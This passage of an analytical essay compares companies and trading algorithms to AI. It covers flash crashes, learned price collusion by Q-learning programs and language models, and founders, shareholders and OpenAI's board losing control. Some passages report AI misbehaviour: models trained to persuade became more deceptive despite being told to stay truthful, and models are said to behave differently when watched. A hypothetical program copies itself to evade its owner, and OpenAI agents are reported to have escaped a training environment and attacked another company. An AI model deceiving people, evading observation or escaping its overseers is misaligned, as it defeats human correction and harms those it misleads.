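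However, their records showed prices but not who was trading, and they acknowledged that other explanations might fit. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed American trading rules instead. The rules require a seller to take the best price on every exchange first, but they don't protect the other prices in each order book. Suppose exchange X has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 300 at $9.80, while exchange Y has buyers for 100 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.98. Someone selling 500 shares with an intermarket sweep order, which is designed for speed, can take the best price on each exchange and sell the other 300 on X for $9.80. The price on X drops by 2 per cent, although buyers on Y would have paid $9.98. A single trader can cause such a drop, so this explanation doesn't require crowding.

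The most recent evidence also points to gaps in the order book. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used nearly the same definition in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* to study 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, almost all of them in American Airlines shares, as investors who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back those companies' shares. The largest jumps in quoted prices tended to follow small amounts of trading. Events were most common just after the main session opened at 9:30 and after it closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many orders and few are left. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a human or a program can cause such an event by selling into one of these gaps.

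They did not know who was trading either, so they can't rule out crowding. But their explanation accounts for the timing and the small volumes without assuming that machines behave differently as a group. Johnson and colleagues are still right that nobody can intervene manually once such an event has begun.

Slightly slower jumps seem even less alarming. In *When Prices Dislocate*, Menkveld and two co-authors (2025) used records of who traded to study 2,637 sudden moves in European share futures between 2020 and 2023, each within ten seconds. They report that more buyers and sellers took part during these moves than at other times, including some who had not yet traded that day. The moves were larger when only a few traders were supplying liquidity, and were almost impossible to predict. None exceeded 1 per cent, so we may learn little from them about falls five times as large.

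### Forced sales in October 2025

Cryptocurrency traders often borrow most of what they invest. Someone with $10,000 can borrow $90,000 and hold $100,000 of bitcoin, but a 10 per cent fall in the price would wipe out their own money. Before this happens, the exchange's program sells the bitcoin, which is called a liquidation. The sale lowers the price and may trigger further liquidations. If every $1 million of forced sales leads to another $800,000, an initial $1 million will grow to $5 million in total. If every $1 million leads to more than another $1 million, the sales will continue until no such borrowers are left or new buyers arrive.

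On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices began to fall. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges liquidated some $19 billion of positions held by around 1.6 million traders in about a day. Unlike the 2010 crash, this one started with real news, so some of the fall reflected a change in what investors thought the assets were worth. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges, and no rule pauses trading on all of them at once. Some exchanges also ran short of buyers for the failed positions and closed other traders' profitable positions to balance their books. A trader who had hedged by betting on one coin to rise and another to fall could have the winning bet closed and be left with the losing one.

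### Accident or aim

The programs trading on 6 May 2010 produced results their owners did not intend, for two reasons. First, Waddell & Reed wanted protection at a reasonable cost, but its program's instructions covered only volume, and the company paid heavily as a result. It could have corrected this by adding a price limit. Second, each fast trader sensibly kept its holdings small, averaging no more than about 250 contracts per account across sixteen accounts, but together they could not absorb the 30,000 contracts that needed a buyer. A firm that doubled its own limit would have taken on a few hundred more contracts and a good deal more risk without preventing the crash.

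The third premise is therefore true of this market, but the crash was an accident that arose from programs interacting, and nothing was pursuing it as a goal. An agent with a goal tries another way when something blocks it, as Volkswagen's engineers did when their software caused breakdowns. But the E-mini's fall ended when trading in Chicago stopped for five seconds.

Selection may have helped make the market fragile, because it quickly favors high-frequency traders with high Sharpe ratios, and holding few contracts raises that ratio. But the people who design these programs know this and may have deliberately limited their holdings, and four days of trading records can't distinguish between the two explanations. Selection isn't needed to explain the selling program, because somebody at Waddell & Reed or its broker chose its settings.

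Selection also works better against some faults than others. Knight bore the loss from its own mistake, and a rival took it over the following year. A firm that stops buying during a crash imposes much of the cost on other people, so it won't necessarily lose ground to competitors. It may miss a profit, since someone who bought 1,000 E-minis at the low and sold them at 3:08 would have made around $2.5 million. But no firm could be sure at 2:45 that the price would recover, and crashes are so rare that earnings on 250 ordinary trading days a year will usually matter far more to a firm's survival.

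## What trading and pricing programs learn without being told

Unintended behaviour is harder to remove when it is profitable. Waddell & Reed lost money through its selling program in May 2010, so it had good reason to change the settings. A firm whose program has learned to keep prices high has no such reason, and may never ask how the program does it. Investors may give the firm more money, which spreads the strategy further.

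In learned collusion, programs learn on their own to keep prices or trades at cartel-like levels, with no agreement between their owners. The best-known experiments first used programs that set the prices of goods, and economists later tried similar programs in simulated financial markets.

### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. For a pricing program, an action is a price, and the situation might be the prices that it and its rival charged last time. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less and less often as time goes on. After each period it updates the score of the price it has just used:

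new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

α is the weight the program gives to its latest result, and ρ is how much it values future profit. Because of the last term, a price that earns a lot today can still get a low score if it leads to a situation in which the program earns little.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two pricing programs compete to sell similar products. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. In the main experiment, their profits settled about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both returned to their old prices over the next several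 periods. In most cases this short price war made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had learned from their profits alone to punish price cuts, much as human cartels do.

### Two traders who know the same secret

Collusion should be harder in a financial market, because traders can't see who placed which order. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with a new short-lived asset each period, such as an option about to expire. Two Q-learning programs receive the asset's future value as an input. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a third group of investors ignores news and buys more as the price falls. A market maker sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders and sets the price.

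A program's profit is the gap between the asset's value and its price, multiplied by the size of the order. Buying pushes the price up, so each program's orders reduce the other's profit. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual, and every contract bought raises the price by 0.2 cents, which is about right for the main version of the model. Leaving out the noise traders gives these results:

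| Behaviour | Each program buys | Price rises by | Each program earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 67 cents | $55.56 |
| Learned collusion | 146 | 58 cents | $60.76 |
| Perfect cartel | 125 | 50 cents | $62.50 |
| One program breaks ranks with the cartel | 188 and 125 | 63 cents | $70.31 and $46.88 |

With little noise, the programs' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, or about three-quarters of the way from that level to the profits of a perfect cartel. The orders in the second row of the table are calculated from that profit.

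The table also shows why a cartel needs punishment. A program that breaks from the cartel gains $7.81 immediately. If the other program then competes for two periods, the first loses $6.94 in each, so it would have earned more by staying in the cartel.

The programs punished in this way by reacting to the last price. After training, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with a sudden extra order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and a little more aggressively in the period after that. The programs were therefore reacting to whether the price had crossed a threshold, even though neither had departed from its usual trading before the disturbance. When the researchers removed the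 last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

Dou and colleagues trace how this habit develops without either program working out what the other is doing. Early on, both programs mostly act at random, and large orders get the best scores. As the random trials become rarer, both programs place large orders all the time, which moves the price a long way and leaves little profit, so that situation gets a low score. A large order placed after a modest price move then loses points because it leads to the low-scoring situation. Eventually a small order scores highest, both programs switch to it, and the price stays calm.

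### When bad luck has the same effect

If noise traders place very large orders, a program can infer little from the last price about what the other program did, so the programs cannot punish each other. Dou and colleagues found that the programs still earned more than they would have under competition. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a period, the other did not react.

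This happens because bad luck affects the scores for longer than good luck does. Suppose a large order has a score of 60 and a small one a score of 55, α is 0.01, and future profits don't matter. If noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way and the large order loses 500, its score falls to 54.4. The program now prefers the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the low score stays. If the large order had gained 500 instead, its score would have risen to 64.4. The program would have kept using it, and ordinary results would have brought the score back down.

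This affects large orders most, because a given price movement costs more on a larger order. Both programs therefore end up placing small orders, much as members of a cartel would. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". Profits were lowest at medium levels of noise, where neither effect was strong.

Averaged over all the asset's possible values, each program earned about $54 a period in the low-noise market, in the units of the table. The investors who ignored news lost all of the $108 that the programs earned together. In the high-noise market, those investors lost $88 and the noise traders lost $20. But most of these losses would have occurred without collusion, because the programs knew more than the people they traded with. In the low-noise market, collusion accounts for only about $10 of the $108.

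Collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the table, the price is 33 cents below the asset's value under competition and 42 cents below under learned collusion, so anyone who relies on the price to estimate that value will misjudge it by more. Dou and colleagues found that the market also became less liquid.

### Building a bubble and selling it

These programs only reacted to what had just happened. In a later paper, the same three economists let their programs plan ahead by anticipating how a trade would change the market later, and they added trend followers to the market. According to Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), when the asset's value rose, the programs bought together and drove the price too high, then gradually sold to the trend followers.

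For example, suppose an asset's value rises from $10 to $11. The programs buy until the price reaches $11.50, trend followers push it to $12, and the programs sell to them as it falls back to $11. The abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) gives two reasons this is difficult to coordinate. Once the price reaches $12, each program would gain by selling before the other. And if one program backs out early, so that no large bubble forms, the other can do little to punish it. When there was enough trend following in the market, the programs still learned to coordinate, using a more complicated version of the price threshold.

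In theory, people could do this too. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend followers, and *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the same effect for learning programs. But human speculators would probably have to talk to one another first, which could leave evidence.

Jonathan Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed such risks in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave before these experiments appeared. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he said that neural networks could learn to profit by amplifying a shock from outside the market. In the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, neither Waddell & Reed's program nor those of the high-frequency traders seem to have been aimed at making prices fall. Navinder Sarao did use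 a program to push prices down, but he planned this himself and the program had not learned it. In the planning experiments, the programs profit from the rise and fall in prices, so they would have an incentive to find a way around an obstacle.

### Language models as sellers and traders

Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about price wars from the text they are trained on, so they do not need millions of trials to do so. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had simulated. The models charged well above the competitive price within a few hundred periods. They were instructed to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet small changes in the wording changed prices considerably. The plans the models wrote for themselves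 suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

Trading experiments have given more mixed results. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats an earlier experiment on herding, with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. Traders herd when they ignore their hint and follow the crowd, and if many do this, prices can rise or fall far beyond what anyone's information justifies. The models acted on their hints in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. With extra guidance on maximising profit, the models set their hints aside when this was profitable, but still tended not to follow the crowd.

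This is reassuring about imitation, but traders can also move together without copying anyone. If thousands of investors ask the same model about the same news, they may all get the same advice. Hansen and Lee found a mistake that could spread this way. The models did well when a green hint meant the asset was probably valuable and a red hint meant it probably wasn't. When the researchers swapped the colours, very few of the models' decisions were rational. Ross, So and colleagues reported in 2026 that models behave more alike as they become more capable. If so, investors who each choose the best available model will make the market less diverse.

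Reasoning can also make a market less stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before answering or reply directly. Markets made up of this model produced a speculative bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence about this model, but other models may respond differently.

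The type of program also matters. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, while language models coordinated less well because their beliefs differed.

Instructions can make a price bubble larger or smaller. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) gave every AI trader in a simulated market the same extra instruction. Encouraging the models to follow trends made bubbles larger, and telling them to focus on what the asset was worth made the market more efficient. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has some control over how the market behaves, but a firm that changes only its own model's instructions may have little effect.

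Training can lead a model to disregard its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters or social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but the training rewarded whatever persuaded the audience, including false claims. Other language models played the audience, so real people might have been harder or easier to mislead.

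### From simulations to petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where software for setting petrol prices became widely available in 2017. In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins rose by about 9 per cent at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby, but did not rise at adopting stations without nearby competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did.

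This pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition. Better demand prediction should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose only rival had not adopted the software. But Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used the software, and had to infer it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They also could not see how the software worked.

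Pricing programs can raise prices without learning to punish rivals for price cuts. Suppose a station cuts its price by 2 cents, and its rival's program matches the cut within five minutes. The first station gains almost no customers and has little reason to cut its price again, even if both programs follow fixed rules. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) also reports that simple pricing algorithms can make things more expensive. The German evidence therefore shows that pricing software can harm customers, but it doesn't establish whether the programs had learned to collude.

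No one has done a comparable study of trading because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The evidence for learned collusion in financial markets still comes from simulations.

One problem with these simulations is that the programs learn slowly. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, in a market that never changed. At one trade a second during American exchange hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500. A firm could train its program much faster in a simulator, but it would not have its rivals' programs to train against. It could use copies of its own program, but what the program learned from them might not work against different programs. Collusion survived when Dou and colleagues' two programs learned at different speeds, but both were Q-learners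 of the same basic design. Language models largely avoid the problem of slow learning, as the experiments with GPT-4 show.

Better learners might also compete harder. In the high-noise market, the programs lost most of their extra profit when α was only 0.001, because a single bad result then had much less effect on a score. A firm has a strong incentive to switch to such a program while its rival still uses a crude one, which should make artificial stupidity hard to sustain. However, when Dou and colleagues let the programs choose their own α, the programs settled on high values and remained crude. The punishment strategy is less vulnerable to better learning, because it depends on an accurate estimate of how much profit a program will lose by breaking ranks.

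Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because a program cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. That is true of programs that rely on a table of scores, but language models may be able to detect it. At the same conference in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they did and behave differently when watched, according to the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 (2026).

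### No agreement to prosecute

Competition law is mostly aimed at agreements between firms. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the European Union's rules cover agreements and "concerted practices". A firm that watches its rival's prices and independently decides to match them breaks neither set of rules. Goldstein explains that regulators have looked for communication or intent because they doubted that people could sustain collusion without talking. Programs that learn to collude leave no evidence of either.

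People who agree to fix prices can still be prosecuted if they use a program to do it. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing software to carry out the plan. Firms that buy their software from the same supplier are a harder case. Dou and colleagues compare this to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a supplier instead of directly. A prosecutor would still have to show that the firms had agreed to something, and firms may buy the same program just because it is good.

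Some rules against market manipulation have a similar gap. American law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order, and Sarao had that intention. If a program learned on its own that placing and cancelling large orders was profitable, prosecutors might find that no person had intended to mislead anyone.

The law could instead define collusion by what firms do. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, discusses whether the definition should cover high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, whether or not the firms have an agreement. A regulator with access to a program could test for this as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing a price cut and seeing whether a price war follows. This would be harder in a live market, where a rival may cut its price because it is losing customers.

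### Can owners say that nobody chose it?

Nobody told the colluding program to collude, but its owner chose to reward it for profit alone, decided what information it would have, and kept the money it made. The lack of an instruction gives the owner a good defense against a charge of conspiracy, but it is a poor reason to let the owner keep the profits or go on using the program.

It also becomes less convincing as more people learn about the risk. The first firm to use a learning program might reasonably have been surprised by what the program did. Since 2020, any firm buying one could have read that such programs can learn to punish price cuts, and it can test its own program before using it. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports Hall's warning that heads of trading will be held responsible if something goes wrong. Breeden also said a human must answer for the models.

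In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may be unable to fully specify an AI agent's objectives or check them from outside, because the agent represents the world in ways humans can't interpret. An owner might then test a program carefully and still miss a problem. Punishing that owner as a cheat would be unfair. But if the owner knew they couldn't predict what the program would do and still chose to use it on other people, it seems fairer for the owner to pay for the damage than for the customers to.

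These experiments also complicate the third premise, that such entities depart from what their creators intended. A colluding program does something its owner never planned, but the owner wanted profit and gets more of it. The program mainly departs from what customers, other investors and lawmakers want. El and Zou's models depart further from their creators' intentions, since they became more deceptive even though they were told to stay truthful. A company that trains a model this way can't fix the problem just by repeating the instruction, and will probably have to stop rewarding sales that depend on a lie.

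## What it means for creators to lose power, tested on founders and shareholders

The fourth premise of the comparison with AI is that the creators of companies and trading algorithms cannot correct or stop them. This is a stronger claim than that these creations misbehave, because a company whose sales model has learned to lie can still retrain the model or switch it off.

The premise is about founders, shareholders, chartering states and the owners of programs, not outsiders whom an entity harms. If the battery company in Alexander's story poisons a river, the villagers downstream may be unable to stop it, but they never directed the company. They would suffer just as much if the shareholders controlled everything it did.

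### Four tests

Creators have lost power over an entity, in the sense that the fourth premise needs, if all of these are true:

1. They tried to correct the entity or to end it.
2. They failed.
3. The loss lasted, so that later attempts failed too or became impossible.
4. Power passed to the entity itself and not to other people.

An imaginary trading program could meet all four. Its owner notices that it is breaking the law and orders it to stop, but the program has copied itself to rented computers that the owner cannot find. It pays the rent from its profits and trades for years, and nobody else controls it either.

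Owners of real trading programs have lost fortunes while keeping the power to stop them. Knight Capital's staff stopped the server that nearly ruined the firm after about 45 minutes. Waddell & Reed could have cancelled its selling program at any time on 6 May 2010. Switching off a program does not undo its trades, and the owner may be left with shares that are hard to sell, but that is a financial loss rather than a loss of control over the program.

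Companies need more careful analysis because their creators usually act through other people. Suppose a restaurant owner hires a manager, goes abroad for a year and hates the new menu when she returns. She delegated the menu, and she is still in charge if she can dismiss the manager. An investor with 30 per cent of the votes may oppose a merger and be outvoted, but the shareholders as a body still get what they voted for.

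It is hard to tell whether power has passed to a company itself, because a company can only act through people. One practical test is whether any group of people could change or end the company if they all agreed to. In the discursive dilemma, a board can have to fit a guard that every director opposes, but the directors could vote to change the board's procedure, so they still have the power.

This is a strict standard. Suppose ten firms pollute a river, and each would go bankrupt if it alone stopped. Their owners could all stop together, so by this standard no company has taken power from them. Someone who thinks that competition itself has escaped control will find this too strict, because no owner can do anything alone. But the owners could solve their problem by supporting a law that binds all ten firms, whereas the owner of the runaway program would still have to find the program.

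Requiring an attempt also has a drawback, because creators who expect to fail may never try, and then nobody can tell whether they are content or have given up.

### Founders whom boards replace

Founders who take investors' money often lose the job of chief executive. Wasserman (2012), in *When Founders are Replaced*, reported that half of the founders in his data were no longer chief executive when their companies were a little over four years old. The board had initiated 73 per cent of these changes, so boards had initiated the replacement of more than a third of the founders by that age.

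Success can lead to a founder's dismissal sooner. Finishing a product and raising a new round of money both increased the risk, because the company then needed different skills and new investors had a say. By the third round, 52 per cent of founders had gone. According to Ewens and Malenko, founders usually control the board at first, independent directors hold the deciding vote after the second round, and investors gain control later.

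Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that a much lower share, 15 per cent of 11,929 venture-backed companies, had replaced a founder. Part of the gap is probably due to companies that failed before anyone replaced a founder, since most venture-backed start-ups end up worthless. Almost 40 per cent of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role.

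Even founders who take their company public rarely keep control for long. In *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?*, Broughman and Fried (2020) collected data on over 18,000 start-ups that first received venture capital between 1990 and 2012. They counted a founder as having strong control if the founder was chief executive and the founders together held at least 30 per cent of the votes.

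| Group of companies | When | Founder is chief executive | Founder has strong control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that went public | At flotation | 41% | 7% |
| Companies that went public | Three years later | 21% | 2.5% |
| All companies first funded 1990–2002 | At flotation | 6% | 1% |
| All companies first funded 1990–2002 | Three years later | 3% | 0.4% |

The figures in the last two rows are so low mainly because most of these companies never went public. Many of the successful ones were sold to larger companies instead.

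Replacing founders seems to be good for business. Companies that replaced a founder did worse on average, but this may be because boards act when a company is already in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used legal changes in 14 American states, some of which made it easier to enforce agreements that stop executives from joining a competitor, and some harder. Easier enforcement made replacements harder to hire. Where hiring was easier, boards replaced more founders, and the companies were more likely to go public or sell for a good price. Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* similarly found that among 6,130 American start-ups, those whose founders still controlled the board or held the top job were worth significantly less.

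Selection may work against founders' control. If companies grow faster after their founders leave, most large companies will be ones their founders no longer run, even if many founders would have preferred to keep control of a smaller company.

A founder who fights to stay and loses is usually out for good, although Jack Dorsey returned to run Twitter seven years after its board dismissed him. But power passes to the investors and the new chief executive, who can change the company or close it. Most founders accepted this risk when they took investors' money. Founders also hold much larger stakes than later chief executives, according to Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), so a dismissed founder may still have considerable influence as a shareholder.

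### Shareholders and managers

Shareholders seem to have a better claim to have lost control of the company. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) defined control as the actual power to choose a company's board, and asked who had it in the 200 largest American companies outside finance. He republished the results a year later in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, written with Adolf Berle.

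| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| Holders of a legal device, such as shares with extra votes | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of a large minority of shares | 23% | 14% |
| Owners of a majority of shares | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |

Means admitted that many of these classifications were careful guesses. In one of the clearest cases, the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder owned 0.34 per cent and the twenty largest together owned 2.7 per cent. A small shareholder could go to the annual meeting, where one vote hardly mattered, or sign a proxy, a form that lets someone else cast the vote. The managers chose the people who received the proxies, so they could in effect choose the directors who were meant to supervise them. Means thought the nearest parallel was the Catholic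 Church, in which the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

Shareholders had little reason to fight this. Suppose a campaign to replace a bad board costs $5 million and would raise the company's value by $100 million. Someone who owns 0.34 per cent of the shares would pay $5 million to gain $340,000, so they won't start the campaign alone, even though it would gain shareholders as a group twenty times its cost.

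Some shareholders did remove the people running their companies. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Robert Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused. He had the whole board's support and kept control of the company's system for collecting proxy votes. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders at his own expense and won 65 per cent of the votes cast. Less wealthy shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain also removed managers, whom they accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

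Historians have since questioned how widespread the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed studies going back to 1900 and concluded that the separation was never complete in the United States, although the idea is still a good starting point. Many public companies have had a shareholder large enough to influence management.

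*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explained why shareholders might put up with managers who do not fully serve them. A manager who owns 5 per cent of a company bears only $50,000 of the cost of a $1 million jet, so he may buy one that is worth far less than $1 million to the business. Shareholders can pay for audits to catch waste, and the manager can pay for guarantees of good behaviour. Jensen and Meckling called the cost of these precautions, plus whatever waste remains, agency costs. If another $1 million of auditing would prevent only $500,000 of waste, sensible shareholders will tolerate that waste. Investors who expect it will also pay less for the shares, so much of the cost falls on the founder who sells them. ProMarket (2021) points out that the paper was optimistic about public companies, although people often cite it as an attack on the managers of those companies.

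Jensen and Meckling would also reject the idea that power could ever pass to a company itself. They held that a firm is a legal fiction that links many contracts, and that its behaviour resembles a market's. If they are right, the fourth premise is false of every company by definition, which is too easy a way to reject it. We can instead ask whether any group of people could still stop a company, because that question makes sense whether or not companies are agents.

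Shareholders have gained several ways to stop managers since Berle and Means wrote, including the hostile takeover. If a company would be worth $1 billion under good managers but its shares sell for $700 million in total, a bidder can offer $850 million, replace the board and still make a profit. Boards responded with the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply, and Delaware's courts have allowed it since 1985. A bidder can get past it by persuading shareholders to elect directors who will cancel it. If only a third of the board comes up for election each year, winning a majority takes two annual meetings. These defences can protect bad managers for a long time, but shareholders can still eventually remove them.

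Activist funds buy a small stake in a company and campaign for changes. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board. It could win with a far smaller stake than Rockefeller's because a few large investment firms now hold many of the votes, so an activist has fewer people to persuade. But the savers whose money those firms invest mostly have no say, so part of the problem of control has moved from the company to the investment firm.

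Shares with extra votes are a more serious obstacle. If a founder owns 13 per cent of a company's shares and each carries ten votes, while all other shares carry one, the founder has 60 per cent of the votes. Shares like these give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Means describes an earlier case, in which a bank controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million car company, through voting shares that had cost it less than $2.25 million.

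Shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg have repeatedly proposed equal voting rights at Meta and lost, and their defeat looks lasting. But they lost to one of the company's creators, who could change its course at any time, and they knew how the votes were divided when they bought their shares.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders tried to prevent both investors and managers from taking over. They set it up in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. When it later needed far more money, it created a for-profit arm, but the non-profit's board still controlled everything and owed its duty to the mission. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat.

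On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal. Within five days, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

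The directors tried and failed to correct the company, and the three who left never regained their power. It is less clear who or what defeated them.

On one reading, commercial pressure overrode the founders' design. The staff owned a stake in OpenAI's future profits and were about to sell some of it at an $86 billion valuation. The company also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Almost anyone in their position would have had reason to resist a decision that threatened the business, whatever they thought of Altman. Founders' dismissals elsewhere support this reading. Boards in Wasserman's data removed founders routinely, but they usually had the investors on their side. Travis Kalanick resigned from Uber in 2017 because investors had revolted. At OpenAI, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the people with the money and the skills wanted him back.

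On the other reading, one group of people simply beat another. Altman and Sutskever were both co-founders, so there were creators on both sides. The directors gave staff very little explanation and had not secured Microsoft's support beforehand. A better-prepared board might have kept enough of the staff to survive. The directors could also have refused to give in and let most of the staff leave, which would have damaged the company but shown that they had power over it.

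Both readings can be true. The pressure came from financial interests that would exist at almost any AI company, but the people who applied it could have acted differently. If Altman, the staff and Microsoft had all wanted to close OpenAI that week, it would have closed, so power did not pass to the company itself. The first reading is still worrying for anyone who designs a similar board, because the same pressure is likely to return.

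Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to Altman's removal and return. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented this as the non-profit board's own decision, made after discussions with both offices.

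The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on conditions that, on paper, give the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, considerable power. It alone appoints the directors of the new for-profit company, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. Bracy and a fellow campaigner write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that a special class of share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole 26 per cent stake. At the end of 2025, its holdings were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

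Critics doubt that the Foundation will use this power. One of them, Weissman, called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Dismissing Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports his doubts. The business also still needs a lot of capital. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft as part of the deal.

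The overlap between the two boards is a more specific problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by campaigners, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company they are meant to supervise. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. His appointment met a condition of the restructuring about six weeks before the deadline.

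Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, tried to correct the company in court. He had left years earlier and sued over its move away from its original form. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that a jury rejected the $150 billion claim in May 2026. Musk lost to people who now run the company, including another of its founders.

The attorneys general have so far been more successful than Musk or the directors of 2023, since OpenAI gave up its plan to end the non-profit's control. Whether the Foundation could now overrule the business will become clear only if the two disagree. The founders' design would have worked if the Foundation's safety committee halted a model worth billions of dollars and the company complied. If staff and investors forced the committee to back down, as they did the board in 2023, the Foundation would have failed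 in the same way again, despite its new legal powers.

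## States and the companies they chartered

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions for OpenAI because a corporation exists only with a state's permission. States also have courts, tax collectors and soldiers, so they should be able to stop a company more easily than its founders or shareholders can. The English East India Company is the best historical evidence that this may not be true. It had its own army, ruled more people than lived in Britain, and had many friends in the Parliament that was meant to control it.

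### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

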